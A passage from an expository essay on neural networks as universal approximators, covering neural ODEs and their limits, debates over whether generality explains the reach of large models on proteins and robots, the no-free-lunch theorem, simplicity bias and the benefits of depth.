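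The conversion to a recurrent network is simpler in discrete time. Suppose the approximation is x → Tσ(Ax + b), where T is now a matrix of output weights. One can feed back the hidden layer's output z instead of x, and recover x as Tz. The rule for z is then z → σ(ATz + b), which is an ordinary recurrent network. It needs no decay term, and b is its bias, so no constant is left over.

Both versions also extend to systems that receive inputs, such as a motor whose voltage an operator can vary. Aguiar and colleagues use the fact that a computer usually changes such an input only at regular moments, so the input amounts to a list of numbers. Within each interval between changes, the state depends only on the state at the start of the interval, the current input value and the fraction of the interval that has passed. Repeating this one-interval function gives the true trajectory exactly at any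 time, including between changes. A recurrent network can then approximate the repeated function up to time T, for every starting state in a compact set and every list of inputs from a compact set of values.

They tested the design on the FitzHugh–Nagumo model of a nerve cell, which in effect is a double well with a second, slower variable and an electrical input:

x₁' = 50(x₁ − x₁³ − x₂ + u).

The network was trained on 300 simulated trajectories, each with 300 noisy measurements. It reproduced the cell's characteristic firing for an input outside the training data, but this is one simulated example, and the input was of the same general kind as those in training. The theorem does not give the number of weights or trajectories needed for such a result, and Aguiar and colleagues list both as open questions. They also note that training minimises the average error over the samples, whereas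 the theorem concerns the worst-case error.

For neural ODEs there are results on the number of neurons as well. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Approximation of Dynamical Systems by Semi-Autonomous Neural ODEs and Applications*, study networks whose weights stay fixed while time enters as one more input to each neuron. Over a finite time such a network can follow any well-behaved system, even one whose rule changes with time, and if the vector field belongs to a class like Barron's, there is an explicit rate at which the error falls. Jha and George (2026), in *Approximation and Controllability of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems*, extend this to systems of the form

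x' = f(x, t) + G(x, t)u,

where u is a control signal. With P neurons for f and Q neurons for G, the error is at most a constant times P^(−1/2) + Q^(−1/2), so quadrupling both numbers halves the bound. One network works for all starts in a compact set and all control signals up to a given strength. It follows that if some signal can steer the true system close to a target, the same signal steers the network close to it too.

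Fixed weights also take much less storage. For a system with two state variables and one control signal, a model with 50 neurons for f and 50 for G has 1,000 weights. A neural ODE with separate weights for each of the 99 steps between 100 time points needs 99 times as many.

*Universal approximation to nonlinear operators by neural networks with arbitrary activation functions* (Chen and Chen, 1995) proves that networks can approximate continuous operators on compact sets of functions. An operator is a rule that takes a whole function as input and returns another function, as when the heating schedule of a house determines its temperature throughout the day. The network takes the values of the input function at finitely many points and the time at which to predict the output. Finitely many values are enough because the functions in a compact set cannot vary arbitrarily fast, so a fine enough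 sample nearly determines each one. The result holds for any continuous activation function that is not a polynomial.

This gives two ways to model a dynamical system. One can approximate its vector field and then follow it in small steps, or approximate the trajectories directly as a function of the starting state, the input and the time. The direct way avoids numerical integration and the errors that build up in it, which Aguiar and colleagues give as a reason for working with the flow, the function that gives the state at time t for every starting state. But if a network approximates the flow as an arbitrary function of time, running it twice for one unit of time need not give the same result as running it once for two units. With a vector field that does not change with time, the two results agree automatically.

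### Maps that no flow can produce

Neural ODEs can also do the job of a feedforward network instead of modelling a system. The input is the starting state, the equation runs for a fixed time T, and the final state is the output. However general its vector field, a neural ODE used this way cannot represent some very simple functions.

*Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Kuntz, 2023) gives a short proof that no differential equation with one state variable can turn every x into −x. The trajectory that starts at 0 would have to end at 0, and the one that starts at 1 would have to end at −1. The second trajectory would start above the first and end below it, and both move continuously, so they would have to be in the same state at some moment. Two different trajectories can never do this, even if the vector field changes with time.

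Li, Lin and Shen (2019) show in *Deep Learning via Dynamical Systems* that flows in one dimension produce only increasing functions and cannot approximate any others. Adding a weighted sum at the end, which could flip the sign, does not remove this limit in general. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) gives the example of separating the points −1 and ½ from the point 0 between them. A flow on the line keeps the three points in order, so no single threshold can put 0 on one side and the other two points on the other.

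In *Augmented Neural ODEs*, Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019) trained a neural ODE to swap −1 and 1. The model sent both to 0, which gives the smallest average squared error when the trajectories cannot cross. A residual network, whose layers each add a correction to the output of the one before, can make the swap with a single layer that adds −2x to x, because the state jumps over 0 without passing through it.

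With more variables, flows are less restricted, but Kuehn and Kuntz prove that the flow of a smooth vector field always preserves orientation. In the plane, for example, it can stretch and bend a drawing but never turn it into its mirror image. Li, Lin and Shen prove that with two or more variables, flows followed by a simple final layer can approximate every continuous function if the error is measured on average. Both results can hold because a flow can come close nearly everywhere to a map that no flow can produce exactly, while being badly wrong in a thin region.

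Dupont and colleagues trained a neural ODE to separate a disc from a ring around it, which no flow in the plane can do exactly. The network eventually approximated the separation well by squeezing the disc out through gaps between the training points in the ring. But the resulting vector field was so contorted that following it took many more steps, and the network did poorly on new points that fell in those gaps.

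An extra variable removes the obstacle. For the function that turns x into −x, add a second variable that starts at 0 and let the state rotate:

x₁' = −πx₂, x₂' = πx₁.

After one unit of time, the state (x, 0) has made half a turn about the origin and arrived at (−x, 0). The trajectories from 1 and −1 follow the same circle on opposite sides and never meet. A pendulum with a small swing behaves the same way. Released from rest at angle x, it reaches −x half a period later, and the extra variable is its angular velocity, up to a constant factor. A neural ODE for the angle alone would fail for the same reason as before, because the pendulum passes through zero in both directions and the angle therefore does not determine where it goes next. This can happen whenever the data leave out some of a system's variables.

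The same device works for every smooth function. Kuehn and Kuntz prove that n + q state variables are enough to represent any smooth function from n inputs to q outputs exactly. The n inputs stay fixed, while q extra variables start at zero and change for one unit of time at a constant rate equal to the desired output. The differential equation contributes almost nothing, because the rate already equals the output. If a neural network supplies the rate, that network is a feedforward approximation of the function.

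Extra variables also help in training. With the same number of weights, the augmented networks of Dupont and colleagues classified 60.6 percent of the test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, against 53.7 percent for plain neural ODEs. The augmented networks also reached the same training loss with about half as many evaluations of the vector field. On handwritten digits, they classified 98.2 percent correctly, against 96.4 percent for plain neural ODEs.

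Memory can take the place of an extra variable. The pendulum's speed, for example, can be worked out from its angle now and its angle a moment ago. In a delay equation, the rate of change depends on past states as well as the present one. Chemnitz and colleagues describe a threshold for such equations in terms of Kτ, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the vector field and τ is now the length of the delay. If the delay is short enough for a given K, a network with no extra variables is still not universal, but if the delay is long enough, the network can represent a given smooth function exactly. Kτ = 4 is enough to turn x into −x on a bounded interval without rescaling inputs or outputs.

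## The view that a general architecture explains wide reach

With enough neurons, and with extra variables or memory where the data leave something out, neural networks can approximate any well-behaved dynamical system for a limited time. It is tempting to conclude that this is why one design now works on text, proteins and robots. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. People can describe every process they want to predict or control as a function or a dynamical system.
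2. Neural networks of one design can approximate all of these functions and systems.
3. With enough data and computation, training finds a good approximation.
4. So one design can serve in every field, and its generality explains why it does.

Premise 1 asks for less than it seems to. Text is not a deterministic function of anything, since many words can follow "the weather is". But the probability of each possible next word is a function of the words before it, and a network can approximate that function. Continuity is no obstacle either, because text consists of tokens from a finite list, and every function on a finite set of inputs is continuous. (David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system is a physical form of the same premise.)

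The theorems support premise 2, within the limits on time and on the set of inputs described above. No theorem supports premise 3, and the word "enough" makes it weaker than it looks. A lookup table stores every example and answers a new input with the stored answer to the nearest one. As examples fill the space of inputs, the table's error on any continuous function shrinks to zero. A lookup table therefore meets premises 2 and 3 as well as a neural network does, but its reach is poor because the curse of dimensionality means that "enough" examples is impractically many.

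As it stands, the argument would also imply that lookup tables have wide reach, which they do not. Whatever sets neural networks apart must affect how much data and computation they need.

### Altman, Sutton and the neuroscientists

Few people defend the four steps in exactly this form. Altman comes closest when he claims that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, can learn "any distribution of data". In the same sentence he adds that it really learns the underlying "rules" that produce the data. Learning the rules would give a model reach beyond its data, and not just the ability to work on many kinds of data. A model that had learned the rule x − x³ for the double well would be right even in a valley it had never seen, whereas a model that had learned only the distribution of some measurements would be useful near those measurements.

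The word "any" is too strong if taken literally. Suppose someone tosses a coin to fix an answer for each of the 1,048,576 ways of filling in a form with twenty yes-or-no boxes. After seeing 900,000 of the answers, a learner of any design can only guess the rest. So the claim has to be about data with some regularity.

Altman argues more from the observed effects of scale than from mathematical results about representation. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts Intelligence Age will bring next leap*, he writes that deep learning "got predictably better with scale" and that more computation and data make it better at helping people with hard problems.

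In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton gives a more historical version of this view. Sutton concludes from seven decades of AI research that the methods that "ultimately" work best are general ones that can use ever more computation, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Sutton argues that researchers who assume a fixed amount of computation will do best by building in human knowledge. But over slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those built on human knowledge. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

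Sutton's essay only partly supports the argument from generality. His general methods are search and learning, which are much broader categories than any network design. In his example from vision, the winning networks also have some structure built in, notably convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Sutton concludes that people should build in less, but it doesn't follow that all designs are equally good. No single result can refute his claim either, because he says general methods win "ultimately", and one that loses today may still win later.

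Neuroscientists have a more modest use for generality. Many train recurrent networks on the tasks that laboratory animals perform, then study the trained networks for hypotheses about the brain. In *Reconstructing computational system dynamics from neural data with recurrent neural networks* (2023), Daniel Durstewitz, Georgia Koppe and Max Ingo Thurm go further and describe training the network directly on recordings of neural activity and behaviour. Researchers can then simulate, disturb and analyse the network in place of the recorded system. Universality helps because they don't have to guess the form of the brain's equations in advance. This approach requires that recurrent networks can express the right dynamics, but it does not depend on their generality explaining their success. Researchers still have to check each trained network against the recorded system.

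### Removing a ceiling

The best version of the view claims only that universality removes a limit on performance. A design that isn't universal has a limit that no amount of data or computation can raise. How well a universal model performs still depends on whether training works and on how quickly results improve with scale.

On the double well, a network whose neurons all square their inputs has a worst error of at least 2, however many neurons it has. A network whose output is made of straight pieces has a worst error of 1/3 with eight equal pieces, at most 0.004 with 80 and at most 0.00004 with 800. The better choice is therefore clear before either network is trained.

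Barron's work offers a simple model of gains from scale. For a target with d inputs and difficulty C_f, fitted with N neurons to M examples, he bounded the average squared error by a constant times

C_f²/N + (Nd/M)·log M.

The left-hand term is the error from having too few neurons, and it falls as the network grows. The other term is the error from having too few examples, and it rises with the size of the network, because more weights take more data to pin down. Here are some values for ten inputs and C_f = 10, leaving out the constant:

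| Examples | Neurons | Bound on squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 850 | 0.24 |
| 100 million | 850 | 0.12 |
| 1 million | 7,400 | 1.04 |
| 100 million | 7,400 | 0.027 |

A hundred times as much data only halves the bound if the network stays small, and enlarging the network alone raises it. Doing both reduces it almost ninefold. In practice, very large networks often do well with less data than this bound suggests, so the third row is too pessimistic as a forecast. The formula also assumes that training finds a good network.

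This version is much more plausible than the four-step argument because it no longer applies to lookup tables, which also have no ceiling but improve far too slowly with scale to be useful. However, generality is now only part of the explanation. Many families of models are universal, including polynomials, so training and how quickly models improve with scale must explain why one design spreads through every field and another doesn't spread at all.

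### One design on proteins

How much one design can do across fields is an empirical question, and proteins are a good test case because on the surface they have little in common with text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty common kinds. The order of the amino acids largely determines how the chain folds, and the folded shape determines what the protein can bind to.

The weakest way to carry a design into another field is to train it again on new data. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-4b micro, a small model specialised in proteins. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports scaling laws like those of language models. Larger models trained on larger datasets improved predictably, both in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) and on protein benchmarks. This let OpenAI experiment on small models before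 training the final one. OpenAI also warns that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value, because it is unclear whether a better score means a more useful model.

A single model can also learn text and proteins together. *AMix-2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Tsinghua University, describes a model that uses one shared set of tokens for words and amino acids, so the same network can answer questions about proteins and design new sequences. Ordinary language models generate output from left to right, but AMix-2 works in blocks and refines each block repeatedly, so every position in a block can depend on later positions as well as earlier ones. AMix-2 therefore changes the generation method as well as the tokens, so it is not quite an example of one design for everything.

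An ambitious test of this view uses general-purpose models to design proteins, with no protein model in the design step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) presents laboratory evidence that its language models can design proteins with reasoning and code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, describes the design of a small protein that binds to a receptor called IL-7Rα. The model first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that fit.

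In one of the two parts of the laboratory work, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binding proteins for five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped select the candidates. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of these proteins, and 35 of them, or 10.9 percent, bound to their target. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, one target accounted for 18 of the hits and another for only one.

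In the other part, GPT-6.2 rewrote the sequences of proteins that already bound to a target. It redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70 percent) still bound. For five antibodies used as treatments, 179 of 272 redesigned fragments (66 percent) still bound. These rates are much higher than 10.9 percent, but the task was easier because the model started from a working binder.

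OpenAI also compared its models with specialised ones in computer tests. The last row of this table is the exception, because it compares laboratory results from separate studies:

| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a fixed fragment | 43.7% (an internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Build a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
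| Fit a small molecule to a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Small binders that worked in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialised help) | 19% (RFdiffusion) |

On the fragment task, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. General models also still trail specialised ones at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence, and oaoage notes that some benchmark scores may partly reflect memorised answers. Губайловский, in *Claude и ChatGPT только начали работать с белками*, reports a result less likely to reflect memorisation, in which new versions of Anthropic's Claude predicted the sequences of little-studied bacterial proteins more accurately than specialised networks did.

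The specialised models helped a great deal with the 35 binders by turning shapes into sequences and discarding candidates that looked unlikely to work. As OpenAI points out, a hit rate depends heavily on how strict that filtering is and on what counts as binding, so the gap between 10.9 and 19 percent is hard to interpret. Sending RFdiffusion's shapes through the same sequence models, filters and laboratory tests would be a much better comparison. Until someone does that, the experiment supports the claim that a general model can do one hard step of protein design, but leaves open whether it can do the whole job.

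### The same models on robots

Robot control is even further from predicting text, because a robot acts in a changing world and its mistakes carry over into the next step. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* tested general language models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models worked as coding agents, writing and running programs to control the robot. The ten tasks included carrying a box to a shelf, playing a melody on a toy piano and watering plants.

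For each task, a model had five practice episodes, then started afresh with only the notes and code it had written. It had to do the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details. This is a sensible way to measure reach, since a program that only worked in the practice rooms would fail.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. It succeeded in all 30 episodes of the toy piano, abacus and conveyor-belt assembly tasks, and in 31 of 70 episodes of the other seven tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. The models did best when the hard part was working out what to do, and worst with slippery or floppy objects.

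That comparison left out specialised robot models, but another simulated test included them. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese article on the RoboColiseum benchmark, reports that four leading general models beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and spatial understanding. The specialised policy Paimon beat all four at manipulation, which includes opening doors and pouring.

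The same tests show how much the surrounding software contributed. When the testers removed the feedback that told a model how far its last movement had missed, its success rate at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 percent, and the average time per task rose from 32.5 to 58 minutes. Without a record of its earlier actions, a system that had placed a block correctly in all four test layouts managed only two. It picked up the block in the other two, then kept repeating the same failed movement. (Recall the pendulum, where the angle alone does not determine what happens next.)

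General models have been quickly catching up with specialised ones. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks systems by their odds of beating π0, an earlier robot model. The best odds rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, compared with 2.4-fold in the year before. Language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every dedicated robot architecture, though most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

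### How much of this is due to generality?

These results are evidence against the view that each field needs its own kind of model. They are weaker evidence that universality explains the models' wide reach, because all the general models here come from companies that train on very large and varied datasets, which include a great deal of biology and computer code. The breadth of this data may explain as much of the reach as the architecture does. Proponents of the strong version can accept this, since they expect data and scale to matter most.

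GPT-6.2 wrote programs for a computer to run, rather than approximating the physics of a folding protein with its weights as a neural ODE approximates a vector field. Its network had to represent a function from a description of a problem to a useful program. The approximation theorems cover that function, as they cover any other on a fixed list of tokens. But programming languages are also general, and a model can learn which programs to write from a century of published science. Some of the reach of general models therefore comes from computers and from the people who wrote the training data.

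Comparing π0 with GPT-6.2 Astra is also weak evidence about the effect of architecture, because π0 is itself built on a transformer and the two models differ in size, training data and kind of output. Isolating the role of generality would require exchanging one universal design for another while holding the data and the amount of computation fixed.

### What the view predicts

If universality, together with trainability and scale, explains the reach of neural networks, then replacing one universal architecture with another should make little difference, while changing the amount of data or computation should have a large effect.

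"Little" needs a definition, because no one expects two designs to perform identically. Suppose one design's error falls like 1/√M, where M is the number of examples, and another's like 2/√M. The second design always needs four times as much data to reach the same error, which a laboratory with more resources can supply. Now suppose instead that the second design's error falls like 1/M^(1/5). To reach an error of 0.01, the first design needs 10,000 examples and the second needs 10 billion. For an error of 0.001, they need a million and 10¹⁵, a gap too large for any laboratory to close by collecting more data.

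The view can survive designs whose errors differ only by a fixed factor. Differences in how fast the error falls as the network grows would be a serious problem for it, because two designs can both be universal while one is impractical. Barron's comparison of adjustable neurons with fixed functions, such as powers, already shows such a gap. A defender can reply that the comparison should include only designs that train equally well.

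That reply is fair as long as people judge trainability separately from performance on new cases. Otherwise they can dismiss any design that does badly on new cases as badly trained, and no result could count against the view. One reasonable standard is to call two designs equally trainable if they fit the same training data equally well with similar amounts of computation. If the view is right, they should also do about equally well on cases outside the training data. Researchers have made such comparisons on dynamical systems, and weather forecasting offers a large practical one, with several designs trained on much the same records.

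The prediction about scale is easier to check within a single field. Errors should keep falling as data and computation grow together, and more data of the right sort should be able to fix the failures that remain. Later, larger robot models should learn to load a washing machine without a new architecture designed for cloth. For proteins, the specialised models that now supply sequences and filter candidates should become unnecessary. Sutton's argument implies the same, but testing it requires a date, or at least an amount of computation, by which the general model should outperform specialised ones.

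## The view that reach comes from a match between networks and the world

Polynomials are also universal approximators, as the mathematician Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885, yet nobody builds translation programs or robot controllers out of them, partly because they need so many coefficients. A general quadratic polynomial in 196,608 variables, the number of inputs in the colour photograph discussed earlier, has about 19 billion coefficients, and a cubic one has about 1.3 quadrillion.

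Sums of bell curves are another universal family:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ e^(−|x − xᵢ|²/2ℓ²).

A Gaussian kernel method uses one bell curve for each training example xᵢ, all with the same width ℓ, and training sets only their heights aᵢ. Wilson (2025) notes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that models with fixed building blocks like these can be more flexible than any neural network that fits in a computer's memory.

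Kernel methods are limited because they always measure similarity by distance between the raw inputs. Shifting a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel flips every pixel, so the shifted picture is as far from the original as a black-and-white picture can be. A plain grey picture is only half as far away, so the kernel method treats it as more similar to the original. A neural network can learn during training to place inputs that belong together close together in its inner layers. Wilson regards this learned similarity as largely what sets neural networks apart from other models.

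Sutherland's (2025) lecture notes, *Universal Approximation*, add decision trees, which classify an input by a series of yes-or-no questions, to the list of universal families. Sutherland remarks that people rarely boast that decision trees "can do anything", although this is "just as true" of them as of neural networks.

So universality cannot explain the difference between a transformer and a polynomial. On the rival view, the difference lies in which functions networks tend to learn and how well those functions match the world.

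### Fitting any labels at all

A universal family can fit every possible labelling of a finite dataset, including absurd ones. Sutherland's proof is short. Let V be the photographs labelled "cat" and W the photographs labelled "dog", and define

g(x) = (distance from x to W − distance from x to V) / (distance from x to W + distance from x to V).

The function g is continuous and equals 1 on every photograph in V and −1 on every photograph in W. A universal family contains a function that stays within ½ of g, so that function is positive on every photograph labelled "cat" and negative on every photograph labelled "dog". The argument does not depend on the labels being correct. Sutherland concludes that, with a universal family, no fixed number of examples can guarantee a good result for every possible source of data.

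*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) describes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels. The networks did not take much longer to memorise these labels than to learn the true ones. The same kind of network does well on new photographs when trained on the true labels, but no learner could do so when trained on random ones. The set of functions the network can represent is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

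### No free lunch

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 shows that every learning method has the same expected error on inputs outside its training data when that error is averaged over all possible target functions, each weighted equally.

A function of two yes-or-no inputs is enough to see why. Suppose a learner has seen the answers for the inputs 00, 01 and 10, and has to predict the answer for 11. Both functions in this table fit what it has seen:

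| Input | "Or" | "Exclusive or" |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |

There are 16 yes-or-no functions of two yes-or-no inputs. Suppose a learner is given a function's answers for three of the four possible inputs and must predict its answer for the fourth, 11. The three known answers can come out in eight ways, and each way leaves two possible functions, which disagree about 11. Whatever rule the learner uses, it is right for one function in each pair, or 8 of the 16. Any rule that does better than another on some functions therefore does worse on equally many others.

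According to Wilson, many researchers took the theorem as a reason to design a special learner for each kind of problem. The field instead moved towards using transformers for nearly everything. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the problems people care about are not a representative sample of all functions. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. Nearly all strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Photographs, texts and measurements usually compress very well, so they belong to a tiny minority, and a learner that does well on that minority can be useful even if it does badly on everything else.

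### Networks favour simple functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for a preference of this kind in untrained networks. Their network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew the weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function each network computed.

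A few functions came up repeatedly among the ten billion randomly drawn networks. If all functions were equally likely, the same function would almost certainly never have appeared twice. The probabilities followed a simple curve, on which the most common function accounts for about one network in 89. The curve covers about 39 orders of magnitude when extended to the rarest functions, though most of that range is extrapolation. All the common functions were simple, meaning that a compression method could describe their 128 outputs briefly.

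Roughly, simple functions are more likely because they put fewer conditions on the weights. A network always outputs 0 if its final bias is negative enough to outweigh everything else, and many settings of the weights meet that one condition. A patternless list of 128 outputs puts 128 separate conditions on the weights, and very few settings meet them all. Valle Pérez and colleagues give a more general argument from information theory, by which the probability of a function f is at most about 2^(−aK(f) + b), where K(f) is an estimate of its complexity and a and b are constants. This argument implies that any bias networks have will be towards simple functions, but it does not prove that they have one. The evidence for that comes from the experiment.

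This left open whether the bias causes good performance or merely accompanies it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by changing the bias while leaving the rest of the network alone. They used the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve like the sigmoid, and drew the starting weights from a bell curve whose width they varied. The network strongly favours simple functions at a width of 1, but the bias is much weaker at a width of 8.

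The task again had seven yes-or-no inputs, and the network had ten layers of 40 neurons. Mingard and colleagues trained it on 64 of the 128 input combinations until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts for target functions of varying complexity. For comparison, they used an unbiased learner that picks at random among all 2⁶⁴ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) functions that fit the training data.

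The unbiased learner did no better than chance. On simple targets, the network with the strong bias made far fewer errors than the one with the weak bias, but both did badly on very complex targets. The strongly biased network usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the weakly biased one usually learned a more complex function.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weak bias, at a width of 8, makes the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. Complex functions still dominate, because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K and the probability of each one falls more slowly than that. At a width of 1, the probability of each function does fall like 2^(−K). This cancels the growth in their number, so the network is about equally likely to start out at any level of complexity.

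This experiment counts against the claim that generality and trainability are enough. Both networks have the same architecture, can express the same functions and fit their 64 examples perfectly, yet one predicts the remaining cases much better. However, it is a toy problem, and Mingard and colleagues call the network with starting weights of width 8, which no engineer would choose, "artefactual". Their 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, reports the same pattern in networks trained on small sets of real images (1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs). Wider starting weights led to more errors on new images, and on the digits the difference shrank when the researchers corrupted a quarter or a half of the labels.

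Mingard and colleagues also separate two questions that people often confuse: why very flexible models generalise at all, and why one good model generalises better than another. They address only the first. A bias towards simplicity that nearly all networks share could explain why networks generalise better than a learner with no bias, but it would explain little about why transformers have replaced so many other networks.

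### Soft preferences

Wilson argues that it is a mistake to avoid fitting noise in the traditional way, by using a small family of functions such as straight lines or low-order polynomials. In his view, it is better to use a very flexible family with a mild preference for simple members, which he calls a soft inductive bias.

His main example is a polynomial, which makes the point that nothing about it is peculiar to neural networks. The training loss has two parts, the misfit to the data and a penalty

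γw₁² + γ²w₂² + γ³w₃² + …,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1. High powers therefore cost more than low ones. With such a penalty, a polynomial of order 150 gives sensible curves for simple data and for complicated data, and it can also fit pure noise exactly.

A cubic polynomial illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the measurements are −1 at x = −1, 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The line x, the cubic x³ and every mixture ax + (1 − a)x³ fit them exactly. With γ = 10 the penalty is 10a² + 1000(1 − a)², which is smallest at a ≈ 0.99. The chosen curve is then almost exactly the line, and its value at x = 2 is about 2.06. If the penalty treats all powers alike, the best choice is a = ½, and the curve still fits the measurements exactly but has the value 5 at x = 2.

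Mingard and colleagues limited the complexity of the functions that a learner could choose. As they raised this limit above the complexity of the target function, the unbiased learner's errors on new cases rose steadily. The strongly biased network's errors hardly changed, because it seldom learned complex functions even when the limit allowed them.

A theorem that Wilson uses explains why simplicity helps. Suppose someone can store a trained model in B bits, using a code they fixed before seeing the data. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on M training examples by at most roughly

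√((B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2M).

Neither the number of weights nor the size of the family appears in the bound. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, a model that compresses to 10,000 bits has an excess error of at most 6 percentage points, and one that compresses to 100,000 bits at most 19. A million coin-toss labels take about a million bits to store, so a model that has memorised them can't be much smaller than that, and its bound is 59 percentage points, which is higher than the 50 percent error rate of guessing. Wilson cites work that used a bound of this type to guarantee an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights.

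Gradient descent may not be the main source of the bias. Wilson describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random until they found a network with a low loss. The networks found this way generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. The method is far too slow for all but small networks, but the result suggests that simple solutions are common among the weight settings that fit the data.

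In language, too, soft constraints seem to matter more than hard limits. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), part of a debate with linguists, discusses experiments that trained language models on English and on distorted variants that no human language resembles. The models could learn the variants, but each was harder to learn than English. The paper argues that the biases that make English easier to learn match real properties of language.

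This argument could be circular, since one could call a problem simple just because networks solve it. One check is to calculate the probability P that a network with random weights fits all M training examples, which requires no test cases. Mingard and colleagues use a bound by which the error on new cases is at most about ln(1/P)/M. If one random network in a million fits all 64 examples, the bound is 22 percent. For the unbiased learner, P is 2⁻⁶⁴ and the bound is a useless 69 percent. Wilson reports that on CIFAR-10 the probability falls as experimenters scramble more of the labels, as it should if it measures how well the network suits the data. The definition of simplicity is less settled. Different measures of complexity agree only roughly, and Valle Pérez and colleagues leave open which one best captures the regularities of the real world.

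### Few, local and repeated interactions

A simplicity bias is useful only if simple functions describe the world. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) argue from physics that simple functions often do. They try to explain why networks of practical size can classify photographs, a question the universal approximation theorem does not answer.

Their explanation concerns how nature produces the data. They describe a source of data by its surprisal, −ln p(x), which is large when x is improbable. Physicists call the same quantity a Hamiltonian, up to a constant, and in physics it is usually a polynomial of degree two to four. The double well is an example. If random jostling keeps the bead moving, the surprisal of finding it at x is proportional to the height of the landscape, x⁴/4 − x²/2, apart from a constant, so two coefficients describe the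 whole distribution.

Networks are well suited to such functions because they need few neurons to multiply. Four sigmoid neurons can approximate the product xy. Once a network has computed the surprisal of a picture under "cat" and under "dog", a standard final layer turns the two numbers into probabilities.

Two other features of physics reduce the count further. Things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, and the laws are the same everywhere. Lin and colleagues work this out for n successive air-pressure readings from a microphone:

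| What one assumes about the surprisal | Numbers needed | For n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| It is quadratic | (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 | 501,501 |
| Only neighbouring readings interact as well | 2n | 2,000 |
| The rule is also the same at every moment | 3 | 3 |

This explanation works better for sound waves than for images of dogs. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that a low polynomial order does not explain what matters, which is how networks find functions that recognise objects such as dogs from pixels. Lin and colleagues concede part of the point, since discarding some of a simple system's variables, or observing them only through a complicated function, generally leaves a messy distribution. A photograph does both, because it records light reflected from surfaces and leaves out nearly everything about the animal underneath.

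### What depth saves

Lin and colleagues also point out that nature often produces data in stages. Atoms form molecules, molecules form cells, and cells form organisms. If each stage depends only on the one before, a network can work back from the data to the cause one stage at a time without losing any more information, which suggests using many layers.

Multiplying many numbers shows how much depth can reduce the number of neurons a network needs. The formula with four sigmoids for xy uses one neuron for each way of choosing the signs in ±x ± y. The same method takes eight neurons for xyz and 2ᵈ for the product of d inputs. Rolnick and Tegmark (2018) proved in *The Power of Deeper Networks for Expressing Natural Functions* that, for a broad class of smooth activations, a single hidden layer cannot use fewer neurons than this if a network of one fixed size has to reach every error tolerance.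 A deep network can multiply the inputs in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs until one number is left, using at most 4d neurons in all. For 20 inputs, the single hidden layer needs 1,048,576 neurons and the deep network needs at most 80.

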